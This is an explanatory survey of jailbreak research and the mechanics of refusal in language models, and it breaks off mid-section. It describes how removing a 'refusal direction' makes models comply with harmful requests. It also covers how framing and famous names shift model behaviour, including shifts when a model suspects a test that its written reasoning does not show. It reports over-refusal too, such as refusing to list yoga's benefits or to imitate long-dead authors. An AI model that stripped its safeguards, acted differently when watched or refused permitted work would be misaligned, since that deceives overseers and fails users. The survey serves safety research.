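# How stylistic framing affects jailbreaks and internal processing in language models

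## How chat models refuse and how researchers look inside them

A chat model is a large language model that its developers have trained to hold a conversation, answer questions, follow instructions and refuse requests they consider harmful. The same model may refuse a harmful request but answer it when only a name, a persona, the tone or the literary form of the prompt changes. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to produce content it was trained to refuse. Researchers study jailbreaks from outside, by counting how often a wording works, and from inside, by measuring the model's internal vectors as it processes the prompt. Both kinds of evidence bear on whether a short cue can affect a model's answer more than a long stretch of procedural text, a claim that sounds plausible but is hard to test.

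### Refusal training

A chat model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This phase, called pretraining, gives the model most of its abilities. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it to imitate example conversations. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model's weights to favour the preferred ones, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some of these conversations contain harmful requests, for which the approved answer is a refusal.

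Refusal training makes a model likely to refuse prompts that resemble the training prompts, but doesn't give it a list of forbidden subjects. Researchers can find out how close the resemblance must be only by testing. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that models with pretraining alone already refused between 15% and 48% of harmful queries, so fine-tuning probably strengthens an existing tendency.

### Scoring an attack

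The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers, as scored by a judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out the common version. Take n requests and allow up to K attempts at each:

ASR = (number of requests where the judge accepts at least one of the K answers) / n

When an attacker gets K attempts per request, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds, so a larger K inflates it. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works 1% of the time per attempt has an ASR of about 60% with 90 attempts. ASRs measured with different numbers of attempts are not comparable, regardless of how the requests are framed.

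The choice of judge, the method for deciding whether an attack succeeded, matters even more. The simplest judge is keyword matching, which counts an answer as a success if it contains no stock refusal phrase. Researchers also use trained classifiers, or prompt a general language model to grade the answer. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks against three open-weight models, with 50 requests per model, and scored the answers all three ways. One attack translated each request into a language with little training data. Keyword matching counted 144 of its 150 attempts as successes (96.0%), while a language model using the rubric from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that grades how useful a harmful answer would be, counted 4 (2.7%).

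Much of the gap has a dull explanation. On one of the models, Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final responses simply translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no apology and no harmful information either. The StrongREJECT rubric catches this because it grades content as well as refusal:

score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c are ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing the answer is. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as a success only if it scored above 0.5, so a middling answer with s = 3 and c = 3, which scores exactly 0.5, fails. They also scored the plain requests without any attack, and Vicuna answered 24% of those under the same rubric. An ASR for a framing means little unless it is compared with the rate for the plain request.

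Judges disagree in both directions, so the difference between them is not just strictness. An attack that wraps requests in nested science fiction scored zero with the trained classifier and 37.3% with the rubric. Human labels are needed to decide which judge is right. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared judges with the majority vote of three people on 596 answers. A dedicated classifier had a recall of 0.974, meaning it caught nearly all the harmful answers, and a precision of 0.835, so about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three language-model judges were more cautious about flagging (precision 0.81 to 0.94), but their recall ranged from 0.65 down to 0.06, so the worst missed 94% of the harmful answers. These were small models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so a larger judge might do much better.

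Larger judge models are still a concern. According to *The Great Pretender* (2026), work by Schwinn and colleagues, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), shows that language-model judges do only slightly better than a coin flip on adversarial tests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites evidence that judges favour stylistic features such as politeness and formatting over factual correctness or safety, and it does not settle whether newer attacks extract more harmful output or are better at exploiting judges. The problem is acute for stylistic framing because a request in verse may well get an answer in verse, and a judge that responds to style will then score the answer's form along with its content.

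Researchers disagree about whether a partial answer counts as a refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), the instructions to human evaluators class an answer as a refusal if it looks helpful but gives only surface-level advice and withholds the core information. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) uses a refusal judge rewritten so that an answer which declines the core request and then offers high-level guidance does not count as a refusal. The same answer can therefore be a refusal under one paper's rules and not under the other's. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses four grades, from full refusal to full compliance, but reduces them to a yes or no for its main analysis.

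Scoring methods also differ in how they treat incoherent answers. Keyword matching counts them as successful jailbreaks because they contain no refusal phrase. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instructed their judge to count them all as safe. Both choices hide how many answers are incoherent. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) altered the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B to make it more compliant, then sorted its answers to 313 harmful prompts into refusals, bypasses and degenerate text. Refusals fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but only 42.2% of the answers were bypasses, and the other 56.2% were degenerate. The refusal rate alone would have suggested a near-total jailbreak, while the StrongREJECT score of 7.0% would have suggested that the model was still mostly safe.

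### Goal and framing

*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) treats a prompt as the product of two factors, the goal (what is requested) and the framing (how it is requested, in whose name and for what stated reason). The paper's example, from the psychology of decisions, is that people respond differently to the same operation depending on whether a surgeon describes it as having 90% survival or 10% mortality.

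They also offer a small model of how framing could flip an answer. Suppose that carrying out a task has several rewards r and penalties b, and that the framing F sets the weight ω(F) on each consideration. The chat model complies if

ω(F) · (r − b) > U

where U is a threshold from training. With two considerations, say usefulness at +1 and risk at −2, and a threshold of 0, equal weights of (1, 1) give −1 and the model refuses. A framing that raises the weight on usefulness to 3 gives 3 − 2 = 1, and the model complies. The task has not changed at all. Farzam and colleagues posit this sum, and nobody has shown that a network computes it, but it states cleanly what a pure framing effect would be.

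Farzam and colleagues point out that not every goal can be combined with every framing in a coherent prompt, so in real prompts the two factors always overlap a little. For example, asking for a story in which a character explains something is a slightly different request from asking for the explanation. Researchers who study framing have to show that the goal stayed the same when they changed the framing, and some experiments do this much better than others.

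### The residual stream and the refusal direction

Nearly all current chat models are transformers, and the most useful place to look inside one is the residual stream, the vector that a transformer keeps for each token and updates at every layer. The vector starts as a fixed code for the token. In each layer an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, then a second block, the MLP, processes each token on its own, and both add their output to the running vector:

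x̃ = x + Attn(x), then x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and its vector has 4,096 entries. Since every layer writes to the same vector, researchers can read or change it between any two layers. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions in the space of these vectors, so that a vector further along a direction represents more of that concept.

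Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a direction behind refusal. They took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, ran the model on each, and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens that come after the user's instruction and before the answer. For every layer and every one of those token positions they then averaged:

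μ = mean activation over the harmful instructions
ν = mean activation over the harmless instructions
r = μ − ν

Subtracting one mean from the other cancels whatever the two sets share (the chat format, the English language, the position in the prompt). The topics of individual requests tend to average out, leaving the systematic differences between the sets. This gives one candidate vector for each combination of layer and position. Arditi and colleagues tested each candidate on a further 32 instructions of each kind and picked the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, with as little other change as possible. Dividing that vector by its length gives a unit vector, the refusal direction.

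The method does not establish that the "refusal direction" represents refusal itself. In an earlier post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the same team wrote that the vector might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing interpretable. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) later gave evidence that harm and refusal have separate directions.

### Steering and projection removal

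Two operations recur in almost every experiment on model internals. Write h for the residual-stream vector of a token. Steering adds a chosen vector v at strength α while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Projection removal, which many papers call ablation, subtracts the part of h that lies along a unit vector r:

h′ = h − (h·r)r

A two-dimensional example can be worked out by hand. Let h = (4, 3) and r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The projection is h·r = 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. The part of h along r is 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84), and removing it leaves (1.12, −0.84). As a check, the projection of this remainder on r is 0.672 − 0.672 = 0. Steering the same h along r with α = 2 gives (5.2, 4.6), which raises the projection from 4.8 to 6.8. Steering pushes every token by the same amount, while removal takes away however much was there, which may be nothing. The example exaggerates the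 damage from removal, which takes away most of h's length here but flattens only one dimension out of thousands in a real model.

Arditi and colleagues applied both operations to 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. When they removed the refusal direction at all layers and token positions, the models refused fewer of 100 harmful requests and gave more unsafe answers. Adding the direction at the layer it came from made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The researchers identified refusals by stock phrases and judged safety with a separate classifier, which guards against some of the judging errors above. Removing the direction barely changed other abilities. Llama-3 70B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 79.9 to 79.8, though its score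 on a test of truthfulness dropped by 2.3 points.

Arditi and colleagues also tested Llama-2 7B on HarmBench, another benchmark, after removing its refusal direction. The model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests without its default system prompt (the standing instructions at the head of a conversation), but to only 22.6% with it. That prompt explicitly tells the model to avoid harmful content. The researchers speculate that the model had lost its refusal mechanism but kept its ability to follow instructions. If so, written instructions can restrain a model without relying on the refusal direction.

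The single-direction result dates from 2024 and comes from chat models of that time. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Wollschläger and colleagues later found cones in which any direction can mediate refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tried the method on four open models that write out a chain of thought before answering. Removing the direction still increased harmful compliance, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and this time it noticeably reduced general ability.

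Korznikov and colleagues found that steering in a random direction also raises compliance, from 0% to between 1% and 13% in their tests. Every steering result therefore needs a random control: the same operation at the same layer and strength, but with a randomly chosen direction. Projection removal needs a random control too. Zhong and Li used one when testing projection removal on a steering intervention that had cut Llama's refusals to 1.6%. Removing the steering direction at layer 22 brought refusals back to 85.9%, while removing a random direction at that layer left them at 1.6%. This difference is hard to explain as a general disturbance of the network.

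### Probes, sparse autoencoders and the limits of reading

Researchers also read activations without changing them. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. It computes w·h + b, where h is the activation vector and w and b are fitted on labelled examples, and predicts that the property is present if the result is positive. Probes for more than two classes work in much the same way. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) trained a probe to identify the language of a prompt from the residual stream of a multilingual model. Its accuracy was 99.6% at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% by layer 18, compared with 17% for guessing, so information about the surface language fades in the middle of the network and then returns.

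A successful probe shows that information is present, but showing that the model uses it requires intervening and seeing the behaviour change. With 4,096 dimensions and a few hundred examples, a linear classifier can fit almost any division of the data, even an arbitrary one, so a probe's accuracy is only meaningful on examples it wasn't trained on. Even a probe that is accurate on new examples may be picking up something the rest of the network ignores. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, harm was readable in the middle layers, yet when the researchers added the harm direction at layer 10, its effect on the probability of refusal words died out before the output. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) concludes more generally that a model can detect a concept perfectly and never act on it.

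Probes have another limit, which is that one must know in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features, many of them interpretable. In the version that Korznikov and colleagues describe, an encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list z and sets all but the k largest entries to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from what is left:

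z = TopK(W_eᵀx), x̂ = W_d z

Training pushes x̂ towards x. Because only a few entries can be active at once, each tends to specialise, for example in mathematical reasoning or Python. Each entry also has its own column in W_d, which researchers can use as a steering direction.

Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, used an SAE to find what feeds the refusal direction. They gave a small model, Gemma-2-2b-it, the request "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", which it normally answers. They then calculated which changes at layer 5 would most increase the projection on the refusal direction at layer 15, and compared those changes with the SAE's features. A feature for sexual content ranked highest, while features for social gestures and farewells ranked lowest. When they steered with the sexual-content feature, the model refused to help with hugging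 and explained that it does not generate sexually explicit content. Features chosen at random moved the refusal projection much less. The study was short and used three hand-written prompts, at a layer they say they chose arbitrarily, but it went beyond reading the model's activations by showing that steering with features changed its output. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, also intervened on refusal-related features in two chat models and confirmed effects across several datasets of harmful prompts.

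### Detecting, gathering, expressing

Lee, Breck and Arditi also described refusal in three stages, and most later work starts from their account. The early to middle layers determine whether the prompt calls for refusal, chiefly by detecting harm. The middle layers combine the results into a signal along the refusal direction, and attention spreads that signal across the tokens. The later layers turn the signal into refusal text if it is strong. The 2024 experiments had covered the second stage, and Lee, Breck and Arditi called the first and third poorly understood.

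Later work has added causal evidence for the outline. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ by a single word to identify attention heads that pick out the harmful word and other heads that write refusal signals while the model composes its answer. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) traces a similar chain in Qwen3-8B, where a detection signal forms at layers 15 and 16, one "gate" head passes it on, and further heads amplify it towards refusal. The full analysis, including knocking out the gate, covers only three models. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that removing a set of refusal features at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B shifted outputs from first-person refusals to impersonal warnings about the danger of the request. Late layers therefore seem to control how a refusal sounds as well as whether it appears.

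Studies disagree about where the boundaries lie. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) places the origin of the refusal signal in late MLP blocks, much later than the three-stage account does. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) finds, across 40 pairs of prompts, that the causal effect peaks in intermediate layers at the tokens immediately after the harmful words, then weakens, and only partly recovers at the last token. Many studies measure only the last token and so miss the peak. Differences in models and methods probably explain some of this disagreement, and a layer number from one model is a poor guide to another.

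The outline is still useful for studying stylistic framing, because it separates three explanations that give the same attack success rate (ASR). A persona or a line of verse might keep the model from detecting harm, in which case the internal signs of harm should be weak from early on. It might instead leave detection intact but weaken the signal gathered from it, which would make the projection on the refusal direction smaller. Or the signal might be at full strength but not lead to a refusal.

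## Well-known names in the prompt

Framing a prompt with a personal name adds only a few tokens and leaves the request unchanged, but the model's training text may contain a great deal about that person. Experiments differ in whether the name belongs to the user or to the author of a text that the model has to judge or imitate. Most of the evidence on famous names concerns the user.

Users often reveal their names without typing them. Claude Code, a coding assistant from the AI company Anthropic, puts a logged-in user's e-mail address in the model's context. A model can sometimes infer the name from prose alone. SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) reports that Claude Opus named the journalist Kelsey Piper from a short passage she had never published. A friend got the same answer on a separate computer, so leaked account details are an unlikely explanation.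 Piper has published a lot, so most users would be harder to recognise.

Unlike an inferred trait such as altruism, which describes a kind of user, a name can identify one person. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026), a study with the research organisation Transluce, tested whether recognising the user changes a model's behaviour on tasks where the user's identity should make no difference.

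### Separating the name from the employer

A famous AI researcher's name is usually linked to an employer, and a model might respond to the employer alone. Zhong and colleagues therefore built 280 identities in four groups of 70.

| Group | Where the identities come from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General population | Synthetic profiles of US residents | Kyle Joffrion, student |
| Unknown AI | The same ordinary names, with the employers of famous AI figures | Kyle Joffrion, MIRI |
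| Famous AI | A hand-picked list that leans towards safety research | Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI |
| Famous outside AI | A dataset of globally notable people | Christian Klien, racing driver |

MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. Comparing Joffrion the student with Joffrion at MIRI isolates the effect of the employer, while comparing Joffrion at MIRI with Yudkowsky at MIRI isolates the effect of the name. The actors, musicians and athletes in the last group show whether any kind of fame is enough.

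The researchers put each identity into a simulated Claude Code session through the e-mail address, the name of the working folder, and a memory file with the person's name and background. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 directly what it knew about the user, it recalled specific achievements for 61% to 71% of the famous identities. It sometimes hedged about whether the user was the famous person or someone with the same name.

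The researchers then ran four tasks:

- **Predicting its own behaviour.** The model reads an ethical dilemma, commits to an action with a yes or no, and says how confident it is that it would really act that way.
- **Estimating its own ability.** The model sees a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, and estimates its chance of solving it without trying.
- **Grading.** The model scores a chatbot's answer from 1 to 10.
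- **Borderline requests.** The model answers questions from OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that may sound harmful but often have a legitimate use. One asks how to create a convincing hoax for educational purposes.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading and Claude Sonnet 5 did the rest. Every identity received the same 100 or so items per task, with one sampled answer to each. The result for an identity u is a shift from the ordinary user:

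shift(u) = mean outcome for u − mean outcome over the general-population identities

The identity changes while the request stays the same word for word, so this setup separates the goal from the framing about as fully as possible.

When the prompt named a famous AI figure, the model's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 1.4 percentage points on average, and its estimate of its own ability fell by 1.5 points. Grades fell by 0.11 on the ten-point scale. The share of trials in which the model wrote out reasoning before its confidence answer rose by 4.0 points. Unknown employees of the same organisations produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so the employer accounts for some of the effect and the famous name adds to it. Celebrities from outside AI left behavioural confidence almost unchanged (+0.24 points in a run without reasoning), so fame in general doesn't explain the effect.

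These average effects are all small, though statistically significant (p < 0.001). Zhong and colleagues obtained them only from tasks and models that had already shown an effect in a pilot. They dropped several tasks that showed none, including one in which the model judged whether transcripts contained reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task). The dropped tasks tended to ask objective questions that the model already answered well, so a name seems to affect the answer mainly when the question calls for judgement.

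### The few names with large effects

The effect varied widely around the average. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, behavioural confidence fell by 5.0 points, and the share of trials in which the model reasoned rose by 25 points. When Zhong and colleagues ranked the identities by their combined shift on five outcomes, Askell and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had the largest shifts. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but took the top five places and eight of the top ten.

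Among 280 names, some will stand out by chance. Zhong and colleagues estimate that sampling noise gives an ordinary name's average confidence a standard deviation of 0.45 points, and that real differences between ordinary names contribute a standard deviation of 0.44 points. The combined standard deviation is √(0.45² + 0.44²) ≈ 0.63 points. A fall of 5.0 points is nearly eight times as large, which is far too large to explain by chance.

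Names mostly shifted the overall level of the answers without changing their order. The model was confident about the same dilemmas and harsh towards the same answers whoever was asking. Grading was a partial exception. In the plain grading task, 28 of the 100 items reliably changed rank between famous AI users and ordinary ones, compared with only 1 in 100 for refusals of borderline requests.

These results describe how a model has learned from training text to respond to a name. They imply nothing about the named person's conduct, views or trustworthiness. Zhong and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had sought different treatment, and they think the behaviour is almost certainly an accident of training.

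### Suspicion moved and refusal did not

The borderline requests come closest to a jailbreak. A second model, GPT-5.5, judged each answer for refusal, substantive help and suspicion, without seeing who had asked. An answer counted as a refusal only if it gave no help with any reading of the request, and as substantive help if the user got what they had asked for. It counted as suspicious if it questioned the user's motive, demanded a justification or refused. One of the researchers labelled 25 answers blind and agreed with the judge on 92% to 96% of them, depending on the label, which is reassuring, but the sample is small.

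On average, famous AI names did not lower the rate of outright refusal, which was similar to the rate for ordinary names. Some names, however, considerably raised or lowered suspicion and substantive help. Requests under Askell's name met 7.3 points less suspicion than the average and got substantive help 8.1 points more often. Under the name of the linguist Emily Bender, suspicion rose by 14 points and substantive help fell by 13.

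The noise is much larger on this task. The study's estimates imply that an ordinary name's suspicion score has a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the most extreme of 70 ordinary names would differ from the average by about 7. The 14-point rise is well outside that range. The 7.3-point fall averages two versions of the identity, one with an e-mail address Askell had published and one with an address the researchers made up from her name and employer. The published address cut suspicion by 11 points, but the made-up one cut it by only 3.3, which is within the normal variation between names. The model may have memorised published addresses because they are easy to find online, which would make their owners easier to recognise.

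Counting only refusals would have shown no effect here, while counting only complete answers would have shown a sizeable effect for some names. Disagreement over how to count partial answers also makes attack success rates hard to compare. Averaging over all 70 famous names would have hidden most of the effect too, because a name that lowers suspicion can offset one that raises it.

None of this amounts to a working jailbreak. The requests were borderline, and Zhong and colleagues report that none of the answers appeared truly harmful. They also note that people have long known of jailbreaks by impersonation, and that researchers generally consider them hard to make work on current models. The study did not test whether a famous name would change the answer to a plainly harmful request.

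### Other models, and the same models without reasoning

Zhong and colleagues repeated the self-prediction and grading tasks on 24 models, including versions of Claude Sonnet and Opus, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini Flash, GLM and DeepSeek. They used only five identities this time: Askell, two made-up people with Anthropic addresses, and the same two people with Gmail addresses. Compared with the Gmail users, Askell's name lowered behavioural confidence in 22 of the 24 models. It lowered grades in 21 models when the prompt quoted the answer to be graded, and in 22 when the answer appeared as the model's own previous turn. After correction for multiple tests, the drop remained significant in 16 models for confidence, 13 for grades of quoted answers and 12 for grades of previous-turn answers. No model showed a significant increase on any of these measures.

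So the effect isn't limited to Claude, which is a little surprising because the name is so closely tied to Claude. Newer versions did not consistently show larger or smaller shifts. The comparison left out borderline requests, so it doesn't test whether suspicion shifts in the same way across different companies' models.

In a fuller replication, the researchers ran all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and this time stated the user's identity in the system prompt. Behavioural confidence for famous AI figures fell by 1.39 points with the constructed addresses and 1.64 with the published ones, much as it had in Claude. When the e-mail address was the only clue, it fell by 0.81 and 0.65 points respectively, roughly half as much.

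The names with the largest effects were different. Yudkowsky came first by a clear margin and Askell came 45th. Angel Diaz, a made-up person with an address at the safety organisation Redwood Research, came second after ranking 37th on Claude. The model could not have recognised Diaz, so it was presumably responding to the organisation, perhaps in combination with the name. Safety identities again filled eight of the top ten places, but no individual name shifted suspicion significantly. Finding that a name softens one model's answers is therefore weak evidence that it will soften another's.

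The longer reasoning that famous names prompt could be the cause of the other shifts. On borderline requests, for example, Claude reasoned before answering in 19% of trials with ordinary users and 51% with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Zhong and colleagues checked this by running the self-prediction task on Sonnet 5 with reasoning switched off:

| Change in behavioural confidence, in points | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
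|---|---|---|
| Famous AI, constructed address | −1.34 | −1.07 |
| Famous AI, published address | −1.52 | −1.26 |
| Askell, constructed address | −5.49 | −5.02 |
| Askell, published address | −4.53 | −4.84 |

The group averages kept 80% to 83% of their size, and Askell's hardly changed, so most of the effect must arise in processing before any written reasoning.

A plain description of the user's job seems to work partly through the model's written reasoning, while a famous name seems to work mostly without it. The researchers took 32 made-up employees of AI companies and added a sentence saying that the person tests deployed assistants for misaligned behaviour. This lowered confidence by 3.82 points, more than the average famous name did. With reasoning switched off, the shift shrank to 1.70 points, or 45% of its original size. For some of these identities, the model mentioned the possibility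 of a test in its reasoning in 48% of answers. With the famous names, a judge found such remarks in only 1.5% of the 14,066 trials it checked, and remarks about who the user was in 0.84%. For Sonnet, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning, so the true rates may be higher.

In the 24-model comparison, older models generally mentioned the user's identity more often in their reasoning. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of its reasoning traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, compared with under 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models. Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 63%, is the exception among recent models. The shifts in behaviour persisted even as these mentions became rarer, so someone monitoring only the written reasoning would now miss most of the shifts.

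Zhong and colleagues measured answers and reasoning text, not activations, so it remains unclear whether a name changes how strongly the model represents harm, weakens the signal along the refusal direction, or acts later, on the tone of the answer. The refusal rate stayed steady while suspicion shifted, which would fit the last possibility, but this is a guess.

### A name against a long rubric

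The grading task also compared the effect of a short cue with that of long instructions. The standard prompt asked for a score from 1 to 10 and the reasoning behind it, and famous AI users received lower grades for the same answers. Zhong and colleagues then changed the instructions to see whether the gap would close.

Small changes narrowed the gap but did not close it: describing the answer as the work of GPT, describing it as the work of "an AI model", and asking for objective, well-calibrated scores. Among rubrics published by other researchers, those from MT-Bench and UltraFeedback left the gap in place, but the one from Prometheus closed it.

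Finally, they had two strong models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, write four detailed rubrics with explicit scoring criteria, ranging from 2,912 to 7,607 characters. All but the longest rubric closed the gap.

A name still moved the grade under the longest of the four rubrics, which could be evidence that a short cue can outweigh long procedural text. The other three are evidence for the opposite, since several thousand characters of instructions were enough to cancel the name's effect. Four rubrics can't settle much in either direction. If length made no difference and exactly one rubric was bound to leave the effect in place, it would be the longest one a quarter of the time. The rubrics also had different criteria, which may be why the effect survived under the longest. The gap was only about a tenth of a point to start with, so a noisy measurement could easily make it seem to vanish.

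A proper test would hold the criteria fixed, vary the length over dozens of rubrics, and report the remaining gap for each. It would also need to measure refusals, because the outcome here was a grade, and a grading rubric differs from a safety instruction.

### When the name belongs to the author of a text

A prompt can also tell the model who wrote a text it is about to judge, without identifying the user. Germani and Spitale (2025) ran a large experiment of this kind in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, using nationalities and the names of AI models instead of famous people.

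Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 contested topics, from lockdowns to the sovereignty of Taiwan, for a total of 4,800 statements. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source. The others attributed the statement to a person, to a person from France, China or the USA, to a language model, or to one of the four models by name.

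When no source was given, the models agreed with one another's statements at average rates above 90%. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. The largest overall drop was 6.18 percentage points, in Deepseek Reasoner, a Chinese model. On politics and international relations, agreement fell by 24.43 points in Deepseek Reasoner, 14.22 in Grok 2, 4.51 in Mistral and 2.64 in o3-mini, though Mistral's drop was not statistically significant.

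Deepseek Reasoner rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation for the 0% was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 similarly rated a statement in favour of universal public healthcare at 95% from "a person" and 0% from "a person from the USA", because the statement did not match the American system.

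Germani and Spitale conclude that the models adopt the view an author would be expected to hold and rate the statement against it, which they consider more likely than hostility towards a nationality. The results for the war in Gaza give this some support, because Deepseek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese authors (+1.17 points) and slightly less with those attributed to Americans (−1.47). If they are right, the attribution changed the task as well as the framing, because the model was supposed to rate its agreement with a statement and instead rated how well the statement suited its author. This is an example of the overlap between goal and framing that Farzam and colleagues warned about.

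Naming a language model as the author usually had a smaller effect. Attributing a statement to an unspecified language model lowered agreement by 0.85 points in Mistral, 0.53 in Deepseek Reasoner and 0.34 in Grok 2, and raised it by 0.6 in o3-mini. The effect on individual topics could still be large. Deepseek Reasoner's agreement with one statement on Taiwan was 50% when the prompt gave no source, and 0% when the prompt claimed that Deepseek Reasoner had written it.

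The content of the statements also mattered a great deal. With no source given, Deepseek Reasoner's average agreement on Taiwan was 91.7% for its own statements and 56.26% for Grok 2's. This 35-point difference, which comes from the statements alone, is larger than the average drop on international politics when statements were attributed to a Chinese author. The models were rating opinions, not deciding whether to refuse, so these numbers can't be applied to jailbreaks. But the experiment does show that a few words about a source can greatly change a model's judgement when it has strong expectations about that source on the topic.

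### Author names that trigger a refusal

In July 2026, ChatGPT began refusing requests to write in the style of named authors, according to tests by Ars Technica that The Next Web recounts in *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026). It refused to imitate living authors, including Stephen King and J.K. Rowling, and dead ones, including Charles Dickens and Ernest Hemingway. *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* (Moon, 2026) also reports refusals for both groups.

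The change seems to have been quick. On 15 July the research outlet No Latency had published an audit of 35 responses from five chatbots, in which ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors but still imitated dead ones. Google's Gemini complied without reservation, while Claude and Microsoft's Copilot added caveats. All of these systems can imitate a famous writer, so the differences probably reflect their developers' policies.

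It is less clear which names trigger the refusal. The Next Web infers that OpenAI moved the line from living authors to authors still in copyright, and ChatGPT did cite copyright when Engadget asked for a mystery in the style of Agatha Christie. But copyright would not explain a refusal to imitate Dickens, who died in 1870 and whose work has long been out of copyright. Android Authority's *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison, in which only the author's name changed. ChatGPT would not directly imitate King when rewriting the opening of the *Odyssey*, but it did imitate Christopher Marlowe and William Shakespeare. Journalists tried only a few prompts, without repeated trials, and a model that samples its answers may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time.

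The refusals were also partial. *Copyright win* (Hajdari, 2026) describes a Fast Company test in which ChatGPT declined to write like John Steinbeck and then, without being asked, produced a 750-word story of the Depression with the broader qualities of his work. Some jailbreak scoring rules would count that as a refusal and others would not. Hajdari adds that users might still get the imitation by describing an author's style without giving the name. If so, the refusals depend largely on the name itself.

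Nobody outside OpenAI knows where in the system this happens. The company did not respond to Ars Technica's request for comment, and its published specification of model behaviour from December has no such rule for text. Willison's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* lists six personal names that, in an earlier episode, made the ChatGPT app stop with an error partway through an answer. Many of them belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. The same names caused no errors through OpenAI's API, so the block was almost certainly in the app, outside the model. The 2026 refusals are fluent and offer an alternative, which looks more like the model's own output, but either training or a hidden system prompt could produce that.

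## What the model assumes about the person asking

A chat model can infer a good deal about users from how they write and what they mention. The user persona is the kind of person the model takes the user to be, for example curious, selfish or law-abiding. *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan et al., NeurIPS 2024) tested whether the user persona changes what a model refuses. It mainly used Llama 2 13B chat, a 2023 model from Meta, with a smaller check on Google's Gemma 7B. This is an early result on models that are now old, and later work supports only some of it.

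### Building a vector for a kind of user

The researchers started from AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful requests so blatant that the models refused all of them. They had another language model make the requests less obvious and kept 100 for testing. About a tenth of the reworded requests had become harmless, and these served as a control. With no intervention, Llama answered 39% of the 100 requests, but only about 30% of those that were still harmful.

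A language model judged the answers and counted any that began to help or showed willingness to. People found this lenient standard hard to apply. Agreement among the human raters was 0.415, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and it fell to 0.378 when the automatic judge was included.

For each trait, the researchers generated about 100 first-person statements, such as "I value intellectual integrity" for a curious user, and turned each into a yes/no question. They ran the model on every question with the answer fixed first to yes and then to no, and averaged the difference in the residual stream at the answer:

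v = mean over questions of [h(question, yes) − h(question, no)]

Adding v at every token of a request should make the model treat the user as having the trait, and subtracting it should do the reverse. To check this, the researchers measured how likely the model was to call it "true" that the user had the trait. Adding v generally raised that likelihood, and subtracting v lowered it. They also built a vector for a user who prefers coffee to tea, a preference that should have no bearing on safety.

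### Describing the user, steering the user and steering refusal

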